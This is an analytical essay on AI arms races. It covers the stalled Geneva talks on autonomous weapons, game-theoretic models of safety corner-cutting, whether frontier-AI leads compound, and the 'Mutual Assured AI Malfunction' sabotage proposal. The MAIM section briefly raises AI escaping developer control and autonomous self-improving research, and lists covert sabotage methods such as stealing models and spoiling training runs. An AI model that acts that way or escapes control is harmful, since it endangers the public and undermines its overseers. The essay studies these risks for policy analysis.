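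On 21 November 2026 a review conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The 128 member states told a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

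The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Support for a treaty is wide but hard to measure. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts all 98 states as supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, while Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

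These states could write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997. It would pressure governments that refused to join, but it would not bind the United States or Russia. Members could also leave if they feared attack. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

The talks probably stalled mainly because the United States and Russia questioned whether new binding law is needed at all, not because compliance would be hard to verify. States banned biological weapons in 1972 without any inspections, so a lack of verification doesn't always prevent agreement. But verification would become a serious problem if the experts produced a binding text, because no one outside an army can easily tell whether a person approved a strike.

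### Is military AI an arms race?

Scholars usually call a rivalry an arms race if the rivals increase their spending or forces unusually fast and do so in response to each other. Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not meet this definition. The Pentagon was then spending less than 1 percent of its budget on AI, and he saw AI as a general-purpose technology that armed forces were adopting gradually. He still feared that rivals would cut corners on safety to deploy new systems first.

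Spending has grown since then, but the figures are inconclusive. World military spending rose 9.4 percent in 2024, the fastest rise since at least the end of the Cold War, but the war in Ukraine and many other factors contributed. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1 percent of its total request. Budgets rarely separate AI from the weapons and networks that use it, so abnormal growth in AI spending would be hard to detect.

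There is better evidence that rivals are responding to each other. In 2023 the United States launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to the size of China's forces. It fell well short of its target. The responses are much faster in Ukraine. Ukraine's interceptor drones led Russia to turn to jet-powered drones, whose numbers rose from about 350 in June to around 4,000 in October. Ukraine is now building interceptors that can catch them. However, countries at war arm quickly, so the Ukrainian case is weak evidence about what rivals do in peacetime.

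Kempkey and colleagues argued in August 2026 that wars outside the great powers serve as testing grounds, and that armies elsewhere copy what works. They say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share such knowledge, and judge that these wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI. They don't judge how large this effect would be, and their conclusion depends on the assumption that capable AI keeps spreading. They add that whether faster competition makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour offence or defence.

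Military AI therefore meets the criterion of reciprocity more clearly than that of spending. Scharre's doubts about the label still hold for AI as a whole but are harder to defend for drones in Ukraine.

The theory predicts that states will struggle to limit weapons that look like widely used civilian goods. The result in Geneva fits this prediction, but the great powers' opposition to binding rules explains it at least as well. The prediction that states race when attack has the advantage is harder to test, because drones favour defence on land but often favour attack elsewhere. Russia and Ukraine have also raced to build them for both purposes.

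## The race to build frontier AI: what being first is worth

In the war in Ukraine, a better drone usually gave one army an advantage for a few months, until the other army copied or countered it. But some of the people who build frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, think the first company or country to reach a certain level of capability could stay ahead permanently. The more a competitor expects to gain from being first, the more danger it will rationally accept.

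### A race as an auction

Dafoe's estimate that each racer bids a third of the prize comes from the all-pay auction, in which the loser also pays its bid. Suppose two bidders each know their own value for the prize, v, but not the other's, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let b(v) be the bid of a bidder with value v.

A bidder could also bid as if its value were some other number, z. It would then beat any rival whose value is below z, which happens with probability z, so its expected profit would be:

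vz − b(z)

Raising z slightly adds v to the expected winnings and b′(z) to the cost, for each unit of increase. The bidder does best where these are equal. In equilibrium that point has to be z = v, because otherwise the bidder would want to change its bid. So b′(v) = v, and since someone who places no value on the prize bids nothing:

b(v) = v²/2

A bidder with a value of 0.2 bids 0.02, and one with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32. The average bid is 1/6, a third of the average value of 1/2.

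The answer changes if the outcome depends partly on luck. In a standard rent-seeking contest, which economists use to model lobbying, spending more raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If two sides spend x and y on a prize worth V to each, the first wins with probability x/(x + y). An extra dollar is worth spending for the first side as long as Vy/(x + y)² is greater than 1. If both sides spend the same amount, they stop at V/4 each, so together they spend half of what the prize is worth.

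The outcome changes again if the higher bidder always wins and both sides know that the prize is worth V to each of them. The rival could beat any predictable bid by a dollar, so each side picks a bid at random between 0 and V. A bid of x then wins with probability x/V, so it returns x on average, which equals its cost. On average, the two sides together spend V and neither gains from racing.

| Contest | Average spending by each side | Average spending by both |
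|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, private values | 1/3 of the average value | 2/3 |
| Rent-seeking contest | 1/4 of the prize | 1/2 |
| All-pay auction, both know the value | 1/2 of the prize | All of it |

The rent-seeking contest is the least wasteful of the three, because an extra dollar buys only a slightly better chance of winning. Dafoe gives half for this contest and a third for the auction, but the half is what both sides spend together and the third is what each side spends, so the auction's total is two thirds.

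### From a third of the prize to a one-in-three chance of war

Dafoe's figure of a 33 percent chance of nuclear war assumes that winning would be as good as the war would be bad, and that the two sides share a single risk. If each side separately created a one-third chance of war, the total would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56 percent. Dafoe has in mind a war of attrition, in which the danger rises for both sides until one backs down. Both sides then bear the risk reached at that point, which on average is also a third of the average value of winning, so his figure can stand for the total risk.

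It is still an average over leaders who value the prize differently, not a limit on what any one of them would accept. If war would be a loss of 1/2 on the auction's scale, then under the formula a leader who values the prize at 1/2 accepts a 25 percent risk of war, and a leader who values it at 1 accepts certain war.

Accepting certain war makes no sense, and the formula allows it only because money and risk work differently. Someone who pays with money keeps the prize, but a state that wins the race and then suffers a nuclear war has won nothing. For a state that would certainly win if there were no war, racing pays only if (1 − p)V is greater than pL, where p is the chance of war and L the loss from it. This means that:

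p < V / (V + L)

If V equals L, the most it would accept is 50 percent, while in the auction it could go up to 100 percent. Dafoe's figure is therefore probably too high, although he expects overconfidence and pride to make real leaders accept a higher percentage.

The assumed size of the prize matters more than these details. If the value of winning is only a tenth of the harm from nuclear war, the auction gives a risk of about 3 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and that pausing carries none. By the formula above, a country sure of winning should prefer racing to a joint pause only if the value of the prize is at least 18 percent of the harm from the catastrophe. A country less sure of winning would need a bigger prize to prefer racing.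 The paper argues that self-interest could therefore lead countries to a moratorium, but it also includes the harm of ending up subordinate to the winner, which gives each country a reason to race if it doubts that the other will stop.

### Cutting corners to finish first

In a race to build AI, the technology itself may cause a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team receives a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

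A working AI is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, from 0 if they don't care who succeeds to 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. When e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 runs a 20 percent risk of disaster, and a leader ahead by 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk.

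If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), so less capable teams take bigger risks. If no team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of μ/(2e). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. The formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
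| μ = 1.5, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| μ = 1.5, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| μ = 3, e = 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer but openness more dangerous. When μ is 3 and enmity is high, the risk doubles if the teams can see each other's capabilities. If capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only when both teams are weak, because a strong team has less need to cut corners. Once the teams can see each other's capabilities, a disaster is likely whenever they are closely matched, even if both are strong. When enmity is lower, as in the middle row, knowing the rival's capability can slightly reduce the risk.

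Extra competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. With five teams instead of two, the 25 percent in the table rises to 70 percent. The comparisons between settings are more useful than the percentages themselves, which aren't forecasts because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

### When luck helps decide the winner

The team with the highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability:

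P₁ = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance results in victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and 98 percent when m is 20.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less to the outcome. If luck mostly settles who wins, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, so states stay careful. Public information about rivals' positions leads them to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6, and safer when m is below 6.

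The race is also more dangerous if the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too. A state that takes more care then bears all of the delay itself, while its rival shares the benefit. This version of the race fits AI better than one in which only the winner can do harm, since every leading company tests powerful systems while developing the next one.

The early history of the atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments thought they knew what building a bomb would take, and work became secret and hurried.

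Emery-Xu and colleagues also attribute the missile race of the late 1950s to a lack of information. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. The US Air Force believed the country was behind, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example fits the prediction that a state takes more risk when it thinks it is weak but can't see how strong its rival is. But it mainly shows a government spending more and hurrying, and offers little evidence of how much safety anyone gave up.

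*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It tested whether human participants choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their place in the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. Whether states would behave the same way probably depends on how hostile they are to each other. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a large gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

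These results bear on the progress data that AI companies began to publish in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported data on the progress of the company's models and admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December with the same kind of data from his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both want companies to use such measures to slow down together when safety research falls behind. If no agreement follows and the race is decisive, the race models suggest that close rivals who can see each other's progress will take more risks.

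### The case that each advance keeps paying

All these models take the size of the prize as given. The value of further advances in AI may not level off the way it largely did for nuclear weapons, because a better AI system can help build the next one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the strongest version of this view the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over most AI research, so that the leading company's progress depends on how good its own AI is. They think its lead would then grow until nobody could catch up, and that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals by developing new weapons, such as missile defences or hacking tools that could stop a nuclear counterattack. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

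Whether a lead grows depends on how progress speeds up. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If the quality of their AI, however measured, doubles every six months, the leader is always 1.4 times as good. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three, the next a month and a half, and so on, the leader is 1.4 times as good after six months, twice as good after nine, and four times as good after eleven, though the delay is still three months. A runaway lead therefore takes more than AI that helps with research. Each round of progress has to make the next one faster, and the leader has to use its advantage before some limit stops its progress and lets the others catch up.

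Such limits may come early. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, AI that makes writing code ten times faster would make research as a whole only 1.8 times as fast.

The most striking evidence of faster progress comes from Pachocki's data on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. The evaluation group METR fitted a trend to the 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by 2 percent a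 year before the change and by 14 percent a year after it.

AI that speeds up AI research could produce a bend like this, but so could a company recovering from earlier setbacks. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers recovery the leading explanation, but does not claim to be certain.

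The figures are compatible with a steady trend that OpenAI may have drifted below and then returned to. Spread evenly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, the whole fall is roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, although the blog expresses doubt about this.

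Loss also leaves out a lot. Kaplan stresses that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that at the same pretraining loss, the capability scores of models that anyone can download still rise about half as fast as those of the best such models (plausibly 35 to 75 percent as fast). So the long flat stretch in OpenAI's curve doesn't mean its products had stopped improving.

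Broader measures did show faster progress, but they point to an earlier cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before. The pace changed in April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length and before AI could do much research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found fast gains, in METR's own tests, in the skills that matter for AI research, and warned that these skills are getting harder to measure. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the broad indices don't show the sharp bend of 2026. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well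 they use longer answers.

There is therefore good evidence for a steep gradient in capability, since models keep improving and further advances keep bringing new skills. The evidence for a runaway lead is much weaker. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would also have to turn better AI into weapons that defeat nuclear retaliation before a frightened rival attacked its project.

### The case that leads fade

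So far, leads in AI have been short. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Models that anyone can download are some months behind the frontier, so even organisations that have never trained a large model can use something close to it.

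These rankings depend partly on when companies choose to release their models. OpenAI's data include an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the public rankings may differ from the real order. A company that used its best AI only for research could pull ahead without moving up any public ranking.

Over longer periods, too, the lead has moved because different companies made similar improvements at different times. nostalgebraist argues this from the Epoch index in a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it in front, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which let it catch up. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Many people instead credited Anthropic's speedup to AI programming tools, but if such tools were speeding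 up AI research, one might expect a company that had already sped up to do so again.

Even a lasting lead in models may not bring an equal lead in power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, by spreading them through the economy rather than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in several new industries, but the United States overtook its rivals by training many engineers and using new machinery widely. Japan led in parts of the computer industry in the 1980s, but the United States made wider use of computers.

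Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to matter more than progress in capabilities. This develops an argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, a company three months ahead gains little, because hospitals, factories and armies take years to use what it offers.

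History supports this argument better for economic power than for weapons. The atomic bomb mattered within weeks of the first test, and no one had to reorganise an economy around it. AI that could find every missile submarine or disable an enemy's communications would be valuable to a small group of officers long before most firms had learned to use it. Diffusion through the economy also takes decades in Ding's cases, which would be too slow to help a rival if a lead became decisive within a year.

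Short leads are not entirely reassuring either. The lead can change often because luck plays a large part, which makes the race less decisive and means companies gain little by cutting corners. But it can also change often because the rivals are almost level, and in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, level rivals in a decisive race are the most dangerous combination. If the companies believe that one of the coming models will settle the contest, frequent changes of leader give each company a reason to think it could win by being a little less cautious.

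### What would settle the disagreement

The value of a lead is more informative than its length. In the example with ever shorter doublings, the follower stays three months behind while the gap in quality widens. If supporters of the dominance doctrine are right, being three months behind should be a much greater disadvantage in 2028 than in 2026, especially in AI research itself. If leads fade, the disadvantage should stay about the same or shrink. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd recommends watching tests of how well AI does long programming tasks on its own, because he thinks those skills matter most for starting a feedback loop.

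The next year of loss data should help explain the bend in OpenAI's curve. If OpenAI has been catching up, its progress should slow again once it uses up its backlog of ideas. If AI is driving the research, progress should stay fast or speed up, and other companies that use AI just as heavily should see a similar change at about the same time.

Progress in AI would be easiest to interpret with computing power held constant, because a company that buys more chips can improve its models without any help from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish data that would let outsiders judge whether AI research will become self-accelerating. He warns that many new methods work better in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four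 times as efficient. Some apparent progress in methods may therefore depend on bigger computers, although he thinks this has little effect on progress as companies probably measure it. Even so, a follower with fewer chips could gain less from copying such a method.

Comparing armies and companies that use the latest models with those that use six-month-old ones would help test the argument about diffusion. If both groups achieve nearly the same results, being first is worth little outside the laboratory. A growing gap in how fast the two groups design weapons, break into networks or develop products would suggest that the models themselves had become more important than the ability to put them to use.

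AI companies are racing, as the theory predicts when being first seems valuable and each advance continues to bring benefits. But leads have been short, and none has brought lasting dominance. The race so far is therefore better evidence of how valuable the companies think being first is than of its actual value.

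## The proposal for mutual sabotage of AI projects: fear of a sudden shift in power

A government that expects to lose the AI race could try to stop the leader instead of catching up. This would be a preventive attack, like the war Moltke wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will act this way anyway and that the threat can be turned into a form of deterrence. The argument depends on AI having high power volatility.

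### Why a deal can fail when both sides want one

War is costly, so there is usually some division of the disputed prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that they hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms. Another is that one side may have good reason to break the deal later, and no higher authority can enforce the deal. This commitment problem can cause a war even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

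Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war costs each side 0.2, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. One state is declining. It would win a war now with a probability of 80 percent, but in the second period with a probability of only 20 percent. If it fights now, it can expect:

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4

The rising state can expect 0.2 from the same war. If they agreed to give the declining state 0.75 of the prize in each period, it would get 1.5 in total and the rising state would get 0.5, so both would be better off than if they fought.

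The rising state has no reason to keep this promise in the second period. A war would then be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state would not need to offer it anything. Waiting is worth at most 1 to the declining state, even if it gets the whole prize in the first period. It therefore fights, because it expects much worse terms later.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 70 percent, a war in the second period is worth 0.5 to it, so the rising state has to offer at least that much. Waiting can then bring the declining state 1.5, which is more than it would get by fighting now. Fighting now becomes the better choice if its chance of winning will fall below 60 percent.

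This example follows Fearon in letting the rising state set the terms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) analyses a version in which the declining state makes the offers. The declining state then has to give the rising state only the 0.6 it could get by fighting, and can keep 0.4. Waiting is worth 1.4 to the declining state, the same as war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell to 10 percent, waiting would be worth 1.3 and it would fight.

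Powell shows that war follows when the rising state's power grows by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides save by not fighting. For patient states in a long dispute, this condition becomes:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d is the share of the prize that a war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys 5 percent, a shift of just over 5 points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. The less a preventive attack destroys, the smaller the shift that can provoke it.

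### The attack on China that did not happen

In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

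The model suggests that American leaders held back because the shift in power would be slow and an attack would be risky. China would need years to turn one test into a force that could threaten American cities. An attack could have started a war with China, perhaps drawing in the Soviet Union, and it might have failed. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack based on their estimates might have concentrated on the wrong plant.

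### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a much faster shift from AI. They worry about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine, for example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times as fast overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

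"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would be in danger whether or not the developer kept control of the AI. The developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage if it kept control, and the AI could threaten everyone if it didn't. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would have less reason to start. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and describes it as the "default regime", which needs no treaty.

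The paper's ladder of possible attacks starts with spying. The last column below is an inference about what the victim would notice.

| Step | Examples | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Poor results that could have an innocent cause |
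| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power supply | The damage, but perhaps not who caused it |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | The damage and usually the attacker |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | An open conflict |

Such projects are hard to protect. Existing defences can't shield a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

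Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this situation to be stable without some effort. In their view, each side has to know which acts the other would punish and how. Governments should improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from reckless regimes. They should also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. And they need ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs ordinary AI services.

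The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the mechanism is different. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. In Powell's terms, it offers states a much cheaper preventive attack than war. Sabotage could therefore replace some wars, but states might also use it against shifts in power that they would otherwise have tolerated. (The formula applies only loosely here, because sabotage delays a rival without settling the dispute as a won war would.)

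### Can rivals see the threshold coming?

The largest data centres are easy to find because of their size and the heat they give off, but it is much harder to tell from outside what their chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and a company that wanted to hide a breakthrough could stop publishing data on its progress.

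Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are close to the threshold, and spies flag 90 percent of these but also 10 percent of the rest. They would flag 9 dangerous projects and 19 ordinary ones, so about two thirds of any attacks based on these warnings would hit the wrong target.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want rivals to accept inspections, and think a state that refused would reveal its hostile intentions. But a state might also refuse because inspectors could learn how to sabotage its data centres. This is another case of the transparency-security trade-off, which a policy of sabotage makes worse.

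The threshold may be unclear. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that governments could identify reliable signs that a rival was about to develop superintelligence. She points out that having a capability is different from using it in an army, and thinks it would be easier to deter particular military uses of AI than to deter its development.

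Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threshold is clear enough in the case that matters most, when a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without people. They add that threats can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on American infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be.

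A change in how a laboratory does research is less obvious than a failed power grid, which weakens the comparison. A company might let AI do almost all of its research but have one employee approve each experiment. The research would not be fully autonomous, but it could be nearly as fast.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier threshold if necessary. That would leave more time, but it would also cover more projects that would never have become dangerous.

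### Would sabotage stop a project?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its paper *Refining MAIM* points out that such proposals assume states can detect dangerous progress and that stopping it will prevent AI from becoming smarter than people. Destroying a data centre might only delay a developer that has copies of its models elsewhere and researchers who remember what they learned.

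Suppose a project needs 12 more months of work, and every six months rivals sabotage it and destroy three months of progress. The project advances only three months in every six, so it takes about twice as long, but it still succeeds. Similarly, Stuxnet broke about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

The threat of sabotage can fail to deter a state even if sabotage usually succeeds. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. If success is worth 100 to the state and an attempt costs 5, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of successful sabotage is at least 95 percent. To deter a determined state, rivals would have to be almost certain that their sabotage would succeed, or threaten further punishment.

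Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway. They argue that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because it could push developers towards less dangerous methods and force them to spend money on protection. The delay would give governments time to negotiate.

AI has probably made the lower steps of the ladder easier to carry out since then, as the British hacking tests of late 2026 suggest. But AI companies can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own security, and have more reason to do so than most organisations.

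Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, but MAIM requires foreign intelligence services to be able to get in. Defenses against insiders and hackers also work against foreign spies. A company could become very hard to hack and remain vulnerable to missiles, but rivals would then lose the mildest forms of sabotage and be left with the most dangerous ones.

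### Would it escalate?

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that states would often struggle to tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But attribution affects how the victim responds. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a government could mistake a fault for an attack, or blame the wrong country. And if it mistakes covert sabotage for a fault, it won't realize that it is being warned to stop.

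Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each government could sincerely believe this about the other's project, as is normal in a security dilemma.

How far a conflict would go depends on how much the attacker thinks is at stake. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Fearon himself disagrees, arguing in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation, so being first would not bring the sudden military advantage that could justify a preventive attack.

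He reasons that a country could respond to better missile detection or defence in many ways, even without advanced AI. It could build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's territory in advance. An attacker could never test beforehand whether thousands of steps would all go right at once. If the secure second strike survives, the shift in power is much smaller than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and a war to prevent it could destroy far more than it saved.

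But leaders might believe otherwise. Karl Mueller, who contributed another chapter to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders expect from AI matters more for deterrence than how close the technology really is. He also notes that China may see no need to attack American projects. It could wait for American companies to make the breakthroughs, then copy them through spying and try to put them to better use. In that case, destroying those projects would hurt China too.

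Mueller's advice partly conflicts with MAIM. He lists hardening, concealment and spare capacity among the ways to discourage an attack, whereas MAIM depends on projects staying visible and vulnerable. He adds that defences alone may not deter an attack that takes few resources and carries little risk, since the attacker can try even when the odds are poor. Covert sabotage is the clearest example of such an attack.

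### Making restraint believable

A rising state could instead try to solve the commitment problem directly, by convincing its rivals that it won't abuse its future power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, without giving up the technology. RAND and CSIS researchers discussed similar ideas in 2026.

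Promises are hard to believe for two reasons. The United States might become so powerful that the penalties that deter it today would no longer do so. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the people who hold it.

Spending money to look peaceful doesn't change a government's incentive to dominate its rivals. Suppose dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government. If it spends 10 on a show of goodwill, it ends up with 90 if it later dominates its rivals and −10 if it doesn't. The 10 is gone either way, so its choice stays the same. A penalty for breaking a promise can change that choice, but only if it is at least 100. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be that large a penalty, particularly if voters like the result.

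Patell and Guest therefore consider larger penalties. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But powerful AI might make the United States so rich that it could afford the loss, or so strong that it could take the chips back by force.

Their more ambitious idea is to remove the option of attacking. They take the term "active shields" from the engineer Eric Drexler, who used it in 1987 for weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in an attack. For example, a missile interceptor might fire only after its sensors confirmed an enemy launch. If such weapons worked, a state could become much safer without making its rivals less safe, which would ease the security dilemma that Jervis described.

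Patell and Guest admit that the obstacles are serious. Rivals would have to check that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them and that the United States was not secretly building ordinary weapons as well. Active shields would have to make up a large part of the US arsenal. The owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would favour the conditions it secretly knew how to fake. A simpler limit, such as one that shuts a weapon down outside a certain area, would be harder to fool because it depends only on the weapon's location.

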